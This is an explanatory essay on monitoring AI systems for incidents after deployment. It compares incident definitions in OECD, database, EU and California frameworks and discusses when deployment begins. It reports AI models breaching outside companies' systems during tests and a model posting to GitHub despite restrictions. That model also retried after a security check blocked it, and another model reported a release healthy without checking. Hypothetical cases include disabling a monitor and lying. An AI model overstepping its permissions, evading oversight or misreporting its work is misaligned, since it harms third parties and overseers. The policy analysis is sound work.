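# Monitoring AI systems for incidents after deployment, and how it differs from monitoring and testing before release

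## The stages of an AI system's life and where monitoring fits

Post-deployment incident monitoring is the practice of watching an AI system while people use it for real work, to find, confirm and record events in which it causes or nearly causes harm. Engineers call this setting "production" to distinguish it from training or testing. Developers also track a model's behaviour during training, hire people to attack it, and measure its abilities before release. The term "AI monitoring", used loosely, can cover all of these activities, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a system comes into use.

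Two kinds of organisation share the work. The developer, which European Union law calls the provider, builds the system. The deployer uses it in its own work or product, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. One company can be both. When they are separate, the developer often cannot see how the system is being used. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, cites an earlier survey of AI companies as evidence that developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer tells them what it has learned from monitoring or from customers.

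### From training to retirement

Anthropic's recent models are a convenient example because the company has published a good deal about each stage. The first stage is training. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic trained the model on text from the internet, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. Nobody relies on a model's output at this stage. The people in contact with it are engineers and paid crowd workers, who choose between answers or try to provoke bad ones, and the property most exposed is the developer's own computers.

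Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and tests several of them, including a version without safeguards (the filters and instructions that developers place around a model to block harmful behaviour). Some testers are red-teamers, whose job is to make the system misbehave. Outside groups, including government organisations, examined Mythos Preview for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. At this stage the testers are the only users, and the test environment should contain any damage, but that assumption has weakened. After an incident involving another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of building and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

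Next, the developer's staff may begin to use the model for real work, which is called internal deployment. Mythos Preview reached this stage on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends). Anthropic had not held such a review for earlier models, but it wanted some assurance that this one would not damage the company's infrastructure. Ordinary mistakes can also do harm at this stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a model that reported a production release as healthy without checking it sufficiently. Such an error could affect customers who have never used the model.

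Anthropic then began a limited release, giving Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity only. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so misuse could now hurt anyone who relied on that software.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the successor in two forms with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and the general public got Fable 5, which has added filters that catch requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model answers those requests instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that the launch settings were deliberately conservative and would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general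 use*, 2026).

After general release, anyone can use the system, and it can harm people who never chose to use it. Anthropic widened its risk assessment accordingly, adding two routes to harm that it had not needed to consider for Mythos Preview: a model that undermines research at other AI developers, and a model that undermines decisions inside major governments. It had put Mythos Preview's user wellbeing tests in an appendix because so few people would use the model, but it put Fable 5's in the main text. Those tests showed that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic addressed largely by changing the standing instructions in its chat app.

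An AI system can keep changing after release. Within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed how one of its safeguards behaved. According to Anthropic's system card for the model's successor, Fable 5.1, the new model performed at least as well on cyber tasks, and its safeguards allowed some searching for software vulnerabilities that the earlier ones had blocked. A model can also become unavailable for a time. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote of a government takedown of Fable 5 after its launch. The model later returned. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of each model's status, shows Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as all active. Anyone investigating an incident therefore has to establish which version was running and with which safeguards.

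Retirement is gradual. Anthropic uses "deprecated" for a model that still works but that it no longer recommends, and "retired" for one that no longer answers requests. It deprecated Mythos Preview on the day its successor came out, and retired Claude Opus 3, an older model, on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model hurts people who depend on it, limits research, and may pose risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. Some systems never reach this stage, because a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

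### Who chooses the inputs

Testing differs from monitoring mainly in that the tester chooses the inputs. In one of Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5, six PhD-level biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a strategy against a hypothetical crop disease, and independent experts graded the results. Three of the teams had a plant disease specialist, and two of the three teams without one beat all three that did. Six teams is a small sample, but the comparison is meaningful because Anthropic had fixed the task, the people and the time.

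Someone monitoring a system in production lacks the control that testers have over its inputs and setup. Users type what they like, in combinations that no tester thought of, and connect the system to their own data and tools. The observer can't make clean comparisons under these conditions, but can see the failures that happen in actual use.

Rao and colleagues explain why testing cannot replace monitoring after deployment. Most tests take place in controlled environments that lack the variety of real use. A generative model can also respond differently to the same input, so one good answer does not guarantee another. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently at other times.

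OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored limited access under monitoring. One company's account of one model does not establish how often tests miss such failures, but it illustrates how monitoring and testing can improve each other, since the company could write the new tests only after seeing the failures.

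### Watching products after sale

Doctors were monitoring products in use long before software existed. In 1848 a girl named Hannah Greener died in the north of England after receiving chloroform for the removal of an infected toenail. Other deaths followed, and the medical journal *The Lancet* set up a commission that urged doctors in England and the colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) begins its history of drug safety monitoring with this case. A legal duty to test came later, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed 107 people in the United States in 1937. A 1938 law required evidence that a drug was safe before it could go on the market.

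Thalidomide showed the need for both review before sale and monitoring afterwards. Its German maker sold it from 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and it spread to more than 50 countries. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, it harmed an estimated 12,000 infants. In the United States, an official named Frances Kelsey withheld approval because there were too few safety data. Elsewhere, the warning had to come from observing the drug in use. The Australian doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* in 1961 that up to 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had malformations, compared with about 1.5 percent of babies normally. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting suspected drug reactions, in 1964. In 1968, the World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme with ten countries. It now has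 more than 150 members, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring*.

Drugs need monitoring after approval mainly because trials include too few people to reliably reveal rare side effects. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) counted the people who had received each of 200 new medicines before European approval. The median was 1,708 for standard medicines, a group that excludes those for rare diseases. In a group of that size, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has roughly an 84 percent chance of not appearing. Proving that a drug increases a risk takes far more people than observing a single case. To show that a drug doubles a risk that is otherwise one in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 participants in each arm of a trial.

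Monitoring a drug after approval also has weaknesses. Spontaneous reports depend on a doctor or patient noticing the effect and suspecting the drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues point out that this works badly when the harm is a common illness with a slow onset. The scope of monitoring can also change, as it did when European rules that took effect in 2012 widened the definition of an adverse reaction to cover medication errors, misuse and abuse.

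Software companies came to continuous monitoring in a different way. Engineers can record what a program does as it runs and replace it quickly when it fails, which a drug company cannot do with a pill once a patient has swallowed it. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 the field was coalescing around DevOps, a way of working that combines software development with daily operation and uses automated checks throughout. MLOps later extended the approach to machine-learning systems, such as models that score loan applications. With these systems, engineers faced drift, a problem they had mostly not had with ordinary programs. A model's performance can decline even though nobody has changed its code, because the data it receives in use no longer resemble the data it learned from.

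Monitoring generative AI requires methods from both traditions. Developers can log activity and change the system remotely, as software firms do, but they do not see many of the harms it causes people, just as drug makers do not. Firms have proposed successors to MLOps, such as LLMOps and AgentOps. Rao and colleagues caution that tools from DevOps and MLOps cover only a small part of what advanced systems require. A server crash triggers an alarm automatically, but a person or another program has to check a fluent answer to find out that it is false.

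### A young practice

The way Rao and colleagues compiled their report suggests how young the field is. They worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the report gives the total as over 250.) The team also reviewed published work, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, sets out six categories of monitoring and the difficulties that practitioners described.

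This is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't measure how well any method works. The team also closed its literature search in June 2025, before any of the Mythos or Fable models existed. Still, the team calls best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent", which is striking for a technology already in such wide use. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants were also unsure who should do the monitoring and who should put things right after an incident.

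The report says little about incidents because it treats incident monitoring as a method that cuts across its categories and that others already study widely. It does include a warning from editors of a public database of AI incidents that the term "AI incident" is new and lacks a clear definition.

A model might delete files without permission during a training run, under pressure from a red-teamer, while helping one of the developer's engineers, at a partner firm, or in a paying customer's account. The loss could be much the same each time, but post-deployment incident monitoring does not cover all five events. Which observed events does it cover, and why only those?

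## What counts as an incident

Most people would call each of those five file deletions an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. The database's slides for a NIST workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), explain why its makers chose the word "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, while "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not describe events. "Incident" can describe an event whether or not anyone intended harm, so it covers both a chatbot's mistake and a successful fraud.

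No consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The four definitions that matter most here come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries; the AI Incident Database; the European Union's AI Act; and SB 53, a California law on the most powerful models.

### Four definitions

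The OECD's definition is the broadest of the four in the kinds of harm it lists. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, based it partly on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, or of several, "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

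- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation. The OECD defines an AI hazard in almost the same way, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

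The AI Incident Database includes some events in which nobody came to harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which "an AI system is implicated". The harm is "alleged" because the database's editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. Before adding an entry, they check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. They classify a danger that has not yet produced an event separately, as an "AI issue".

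The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that has one of the following results, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
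- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident" itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the duty to report serious incidents, partly fills this gap with examples such as misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These count as serious incidents only if they lead to one of the listed results.

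This guidance is still a draft. The Commission released it in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to be public. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the definition in Article 3(49), but it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. High-risk systems are those that the Act regulates most strictly because of where they are used, such as in recruitment or credit scoring. The Article 73 duty concerns only these systems, so it will probably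 have little practical effect before those dates.

California's SB 53 sets the highest bar. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive copy, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
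- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have adopted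 the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

### Cause, severity and misuse

Under all four definitions, the AI system can be one cause among several. The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The European Commission proposes a similar test and gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by choosing the wrong treatment after relying on an AI system's faulty reading of a scan. A loose connection with AI is not enough. For example, the database leaves out a leak of employee data from a company's AI project if ordinary access controls caused the leak and no AI component did.

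The definitions differ more over severity. The OECD counts damage to a company's reputation, while the EU counts harm to health or property only if it is serious. Under the Commission's draft, an injury is serious if it puts someone in hospital, and property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The loss should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price.

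Article 3(49) does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights, but the Commission would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident" closely resembles the EU's, but it also covers labour rights, intellectual property rights and harm to communities, which Article 3(49) does not mention by name.

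Harm can also build up slowly. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in their wording so that many small incidents could together amount to a serious one. SB 53 measures a catastrophe by the deaths or losses from a single incident. A chatbot that gave slightly harmful diet advice to a million people could therefore cause a serious incident in the OECD's sense and still fall outside SB 53.

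California's legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident in response to opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, one change limited some kinds of incident to cases in which harm had actually occurred. Arnold and Llerena object that this is an exceptionally high bar for a basic and undemanding reporting duty. If only mass deaths or enormous losses trigger a report, they argue, the government learns little it would not have known anyway.

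The European Commission's case for a high threshold is that authorities could otherwise receive a flood of reports that require no action. That is a good reason to limit what companies must send to a regulator, but a much weaker reason for a company to limit what it looks for in its own systems, since it must find events before it can sort the minor ones from the major ones.

The definitions also treat misuse differently. The OECD's definition of "use" includes deliberate misuse and uses the developer never intended. The database applies the same rule, so a scam that relies on a fake video counts even if the video generator worked as designed. The Commission's narrower draft covers a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but excludes harm from users' unexpected errors or unexpected use. A developer could therefore argue that it could not have foreseen what a criminal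 did. Under SB 53, a model's expert help to a human weapon-maker can count towards a catastrophic risk, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control.

### Flaws, hazards, near misses and bugs

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses, and the system ignores decimal commas, so it reads 2,5 milligrams as 25. This is a flaw whether or not anyone is using the system. A flaw that an attacker could exploit, for example to obtain patient records, is a vulnerability.

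Suppose a hospital's doctors write prescriptions with decimal commas, and the hospital installs an AI system that misreads them. The flaw is a hazard once the system is installed, because it could plausibly hurt a patient, even though it has not done so yet. If the system mistakenly suggests 25 milligrams one evening and a nurse notices before giving the drug, the event is a near miss. If nobody notices the mistake the next evening and a patient becomes seriously ill, that event is an incident.

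An ordinary bug is a fault that is unlikely to cause harm, such as a misplaced logo on the hospital's printed reports. Whether a fault is only a bug can depend on the setting. The database normally leaves out routine downtime, but its editors would have grounds to include an outage of the dosing system that caused a patient to miss an urgent treatment.

Misuse describes how an event came about, so it can overlap with the other categories. If an employee tricks the system into approving opioids and then sells them, that is an incident caused by misuse. The same misuse leads only to a near miss if a pharmacist becomes suspicious and refuses to hand over the drugs.

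Near misses cause the most confusion because definitions differ on whether they count as incidents. Perset and Aranda classify a near miss as a hazard. The AI Incident Database and the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* count many near misses as incidents. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened at a hospital and still report different numbers of incidents. Comparing incident counts from different sources requires first checking how each source classifies near misses.

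Whether an event counts in the database also depends on what prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's example, if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This rule is sensible for a public archive, which would otherwise have to record every blocked request, but it excludes too much for the organisation that runs the robot. If the automatic shutdown has worked 40 times in a week, the organisation should find out why the robot keeps moving abnormally, because the shutdown may fail next time.

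### Five invented cases

Applying all four definitions to the same events shows more clearly how the definitions differ. The events are invented, and each involves a general-purpose AI assistant already available to the public.

1. **A wrong answer that nobody acts on.** A user photographs a poisonous mushroom, and the assistant identifies it as edible. The user was only curious and leaves it in the ground.
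2. **A wrong answer that injures someone.** Another user gets the same answer, eats the mushroom and spends a week in hospital.
3. **A jailbreak found by a paid tester.** A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. A tester working for the developer uses one to obtain ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The tester reports the jailbreak, and nobody runs the program.
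4. **The same jailbreak used by a criminal.** A criminal discovers the wording, obtains the ransomware and uses it against a small company, which permanently loses its customer records.
5. **A harmful action blocked at the last step.** The assistant handles a company's accounts. It accepts a forged invoice and orders a payment to a fraudster, but the payment is stopped before any money leaves the account.

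| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong answer, nobody acts on it | Hazard | Usually an issue or a product error | No | No |
| 2. Wrong answer injures someone | Incident | Incident | Yes | No |
| 3. Jailbreak found by a paid tester | Hazard | Usually an issue | No | No |
| 4. Same jailbreak used by a criminal | Incident | Incident | Yes, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and the damage is serious | No |
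| 5. Harmful action blocked at the last step | Hazard (near miss) | Incident if something outside the system blocked it; usually not if a built-in safeguard did | No | No |

The assistant gives the same answer in both mushroom cases, and only the user's response makes one of them an incident. Someone who sees only the assistant's output cannot tell the two cases apart. To confirm an incident, the developer needs information from outside the system, such as a complaint from the user or a report from the hospital.

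The EU column shows only whether an event fits the definition, not whether anyone has to report it. The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose assistant may not be one. Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The European Commission notes that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so it refers developers of these models to a code of practice and a separate set of guidelines.

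The tester's discovery could affect how EU law treats the criminal's attack. The developer might have been able to call the misuse unforeseeable if nobody had known about the jailbreak, but that is much harder to argue after its own tester has reported the exact wording.

None of the five cases meets SB 53's definition. The mushroom injures one person, and nobody has lost control of the assistant. The criminal directs the ransomware attack, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak, in which a person deceives the model. The blocked payment would come closer to meeting the definition if the assistant had hidden the order from its developer's monitoring, but the deception would still have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

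### Incidents during development and testing

None of the four definitions requires the system to have been released. The OECD's wording explicitly includes development. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright before the model is in wide use.

The OECD's public monitor, which collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards, also applies the definition to testing. In 2026, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The monitor has at least two entries on these breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. Both classify the breaches as incidents because harm had already occurred. However, one attributes the harm to the "use" of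 the models and lists harm to rights, while the other attributes it to a "malfunction" and lists economic or property harm.

An AI system wrote these explanations, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view, so the entries are weak evidence of what OECD officials think. The classification is still a reasonable reading of the definition, which covers harm to organisations and does not limit it to any stage.

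The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that "remain inside testing" and have no consequences elsewhere. A dangerous answer from a model during a test would not usually count as an incident. If the model damaged another company's computers during the same test, that could count, because the harm would have reached someone outside.

European law is harder to apply. The Commission's draft guidance assesses events against a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, which is an awkward fit for a model that its developer has not yet offered to anyone. General-purpose models come under the separate duty in Article 55. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable under the Act, but warn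 that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the breach to the European AI Office.

SB 53's definition is the only one of the four that mentions evaluations, and it makes an exception for them only in the clause on deception. For example, a developer might test whether a model will switch off the program that monitors it by making this the easiest way to finish a task. If the model switches off the program and then lies about it, the developer does not have to report this. Without the exception, a developer might have to file a report every time such a test revealed deception, which would be a reason to run fewer of them.

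The exception doesn't cover deception that appears unexpectedly in a test of something else. If the model switched off its monitor during a test of its chemistry knowledge, the exception would not apply, because the developer had not designed that test to elicit deception. The event would still have to meet the clause's other conditions to be reportable. The exception also doesn't apply to the other kinds of critical safety incident. If a developer lost control of a model during a test and someone died, the event would qualify, even if the test was meant to see whether the model would try to escape.

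The wording leaves unclear whether the exception applies when a model deceives its developer during a test of deception, but in a way the developer had not planned, such as by altering the test's records. The exception would apply if "this behavior" means deception in general, but perhaps not if it means the particular method the test was designed to elicit. Arnold and Llerena favour the narrower reading in their analysis of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had designed the evaluation involved in the breach to measure its models' offensive cyber abilities, but Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exception arguably does not apply to an unexpected attack on a real company.

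If they are right, the breach may fall outside SB 53 for other reasons. It caused no physical injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets all of that clause's conditions. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or may simply have used every available means to complete the task. They think the hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

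Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, is more definite than Arnold and Llerena that the law did not cover the breach, and reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because the answer depends partly on whether the models tried to hide their actions, which the public accounts available to them in July did not establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

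In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. But the law also requires the state's reporting form to include a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, which can happen before any release.

European medical device law avoids this ambiguity. As the European Commission notes in its draft, the law's definition of an incident refers to a device "made available on the market", so a prototype that fails in a laboratory does not qualify. The four AI definitions contain no similar phrase. Anyone who wants to limit incident monitoring to AI systems in real use has to add that limit and decide when real use begins.

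## When deployment begins and ends

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, and during a security test that month the model reaches another company's website. In April the developer's engineers start writing code with it, in May ten partner firms get access, and in June anyone can sign up. Deployment began in March if it means contact with the outside world, in April if it means use for real work, in May if it means supply to others, and in June if it means general release. The definition chosen determines which failures count as happening after deployment and, under some laws, when the developer's duties begin.

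### Working operation, supply and exposure

Rao and colleagues define post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application". Because partial operation is enough, a system can qualify when a single department uses it for a few tasks. The definition also doesn't restrict who the users are, so the engineers' work in April would count.

The same software can be in testing and in production at once. A bank might run two copies of a chatbot, one on a test server with invented accounts and one on its website. Only the copy on the website is in production, because customers act on its answers.

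Rao and colleagues do not define "working operation", and work and testing often overlap. An engineer who uses a new model to fix a real bug, then tells colleagues how well the model did, is both working and testing the model.

Legislators have mostly tied their rules to supply, which is easier to prove. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines "placing on the market" as "the first making available of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" in the Union. Making available means supplying the system or model in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own loan officers therefore puts it into service without selling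 it. The European Union left both definitions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

The own-use rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose models as such. For models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of placing on the market, such as offering a model through a cloud service or a mobile app. The examples also include using a model internally, if that use is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects people's rights in the Union. An insurer that trained its own model and used it to decide customers' claims could therefore have placed the model on the market, although nobody outside the company ever received it.

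The Commission based its list on one of the Act's recitals, but this example stretches the ordinary meaning of "supply". The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so without this exception it could not send an unfinished model to outside safety testers until it had published one.

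Deployment could also be defined by exposure to real tasks or real systems. Neither law defines it this way, nor does NIST, but this exposure makes harm possible. A model can have one kind of exposure without the other. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a model on an offline laptop gives it a real task but no outside system to damage. A model in a hacking test has no real task, but it can damage a stranger's server if the barrier between the test and the internet is faulty.

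European law distinguishes this kind of exposure from deployment. The AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation. A trial that meets the Act's conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, but the Act's exemption for research before release does not cover such trials.

If exposure defines deployment, a developer may learn too late that a system counts as deployed. A hacking test would become a deployment when its containment failed, and nobody could have known beforehand which rules applied. Exposure is a better guide to where a developer should watch closely, since the developer usually knows in advance which tests connect a model to the internet.

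### Use by the developer's own staff

Internal deployment can come before a public release or happen without one. There are few users, and the developer knows who they are and can stop the model quickly. However, the model may be working on the developer's own code and computers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI's priority is to contain models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. This order is sensible because employees are less likely than strangers to misuse a model, so the model's own behaviour is the larger concern while only staff have access.

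OpenAI also ties some safeguards to what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For a model like this, OpenAI's duty to protect against harm begins before deployment, however deployment is defined.

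*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique from April 2025, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but called the proposed safeguards inadequate and objected that the framework did not specify how much assurance they had to provide. The rules may have changed since then. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

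Anthropic held its 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before staff could use the model, so the first internal use required a separate decision. Google DeepMind announced a more limited change in September 2025, extending the safety reviews it held before public launches to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research.

SB 53 sets minimum requirements for all three companies, because it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law's wording shows that California's legislators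 did not regard internal use as deployment but still thought it dangerous enough to regulate.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, the same developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a late change to the bill removed these assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. Outsiders can therefore compare the companies' published rules for internal deployment but not the risks each company found when it applied them.

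### OpenAI's long-running model

The model that OpenAI described in July 2026, after limited use by its own staff, shows why the definition of deployment matters. OpenAI had built it to work alone on a problem for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model's persistence also caused trouble, because it often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop.

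In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so despite restrictions meant to prevent outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it. Six later record-setting entries cited it.

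In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, even after a security check had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved.

The company paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It had also noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reviewed the whole sequence of actions. It could pause a session and alert the user, who then decided whether to continue.

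OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so it would have been a near miss in production, but here it was a test result because it happened in a replay.

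OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI did not publish the number of users, sessions or failures, and it acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour.

Under Rao and colleagues' definition, the monitoring of staff use was post-deployment monitoring, because the staff had put the model into at least partial working operation and any type of measurement counts as monitoring. OpenAI also called this use deployment when it wrote of pausing "internal deployment".

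Under SB 53 the model was not deployed, because OpenAI's employees are not a third party. It was probably not deployed under EU law either. OpenAI reported no use in the EU, and research on a mathematical conjecture is not an internal process that is essential to a product or affects people's rights. If exposure were the test, the model would count as deployed, because it had real tasks and could reach real systems.

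The posting on GitHub is harder to classify. OpenAI says it happened during an "internal evaluation", which suggests that nobody was relying on the model for work at the time. If so, the model was not in working operation, even though strangers saw the result and built on it. A monitor that ran only during ordinary staff work would have missed the most public of these failures.

### Previews and trials

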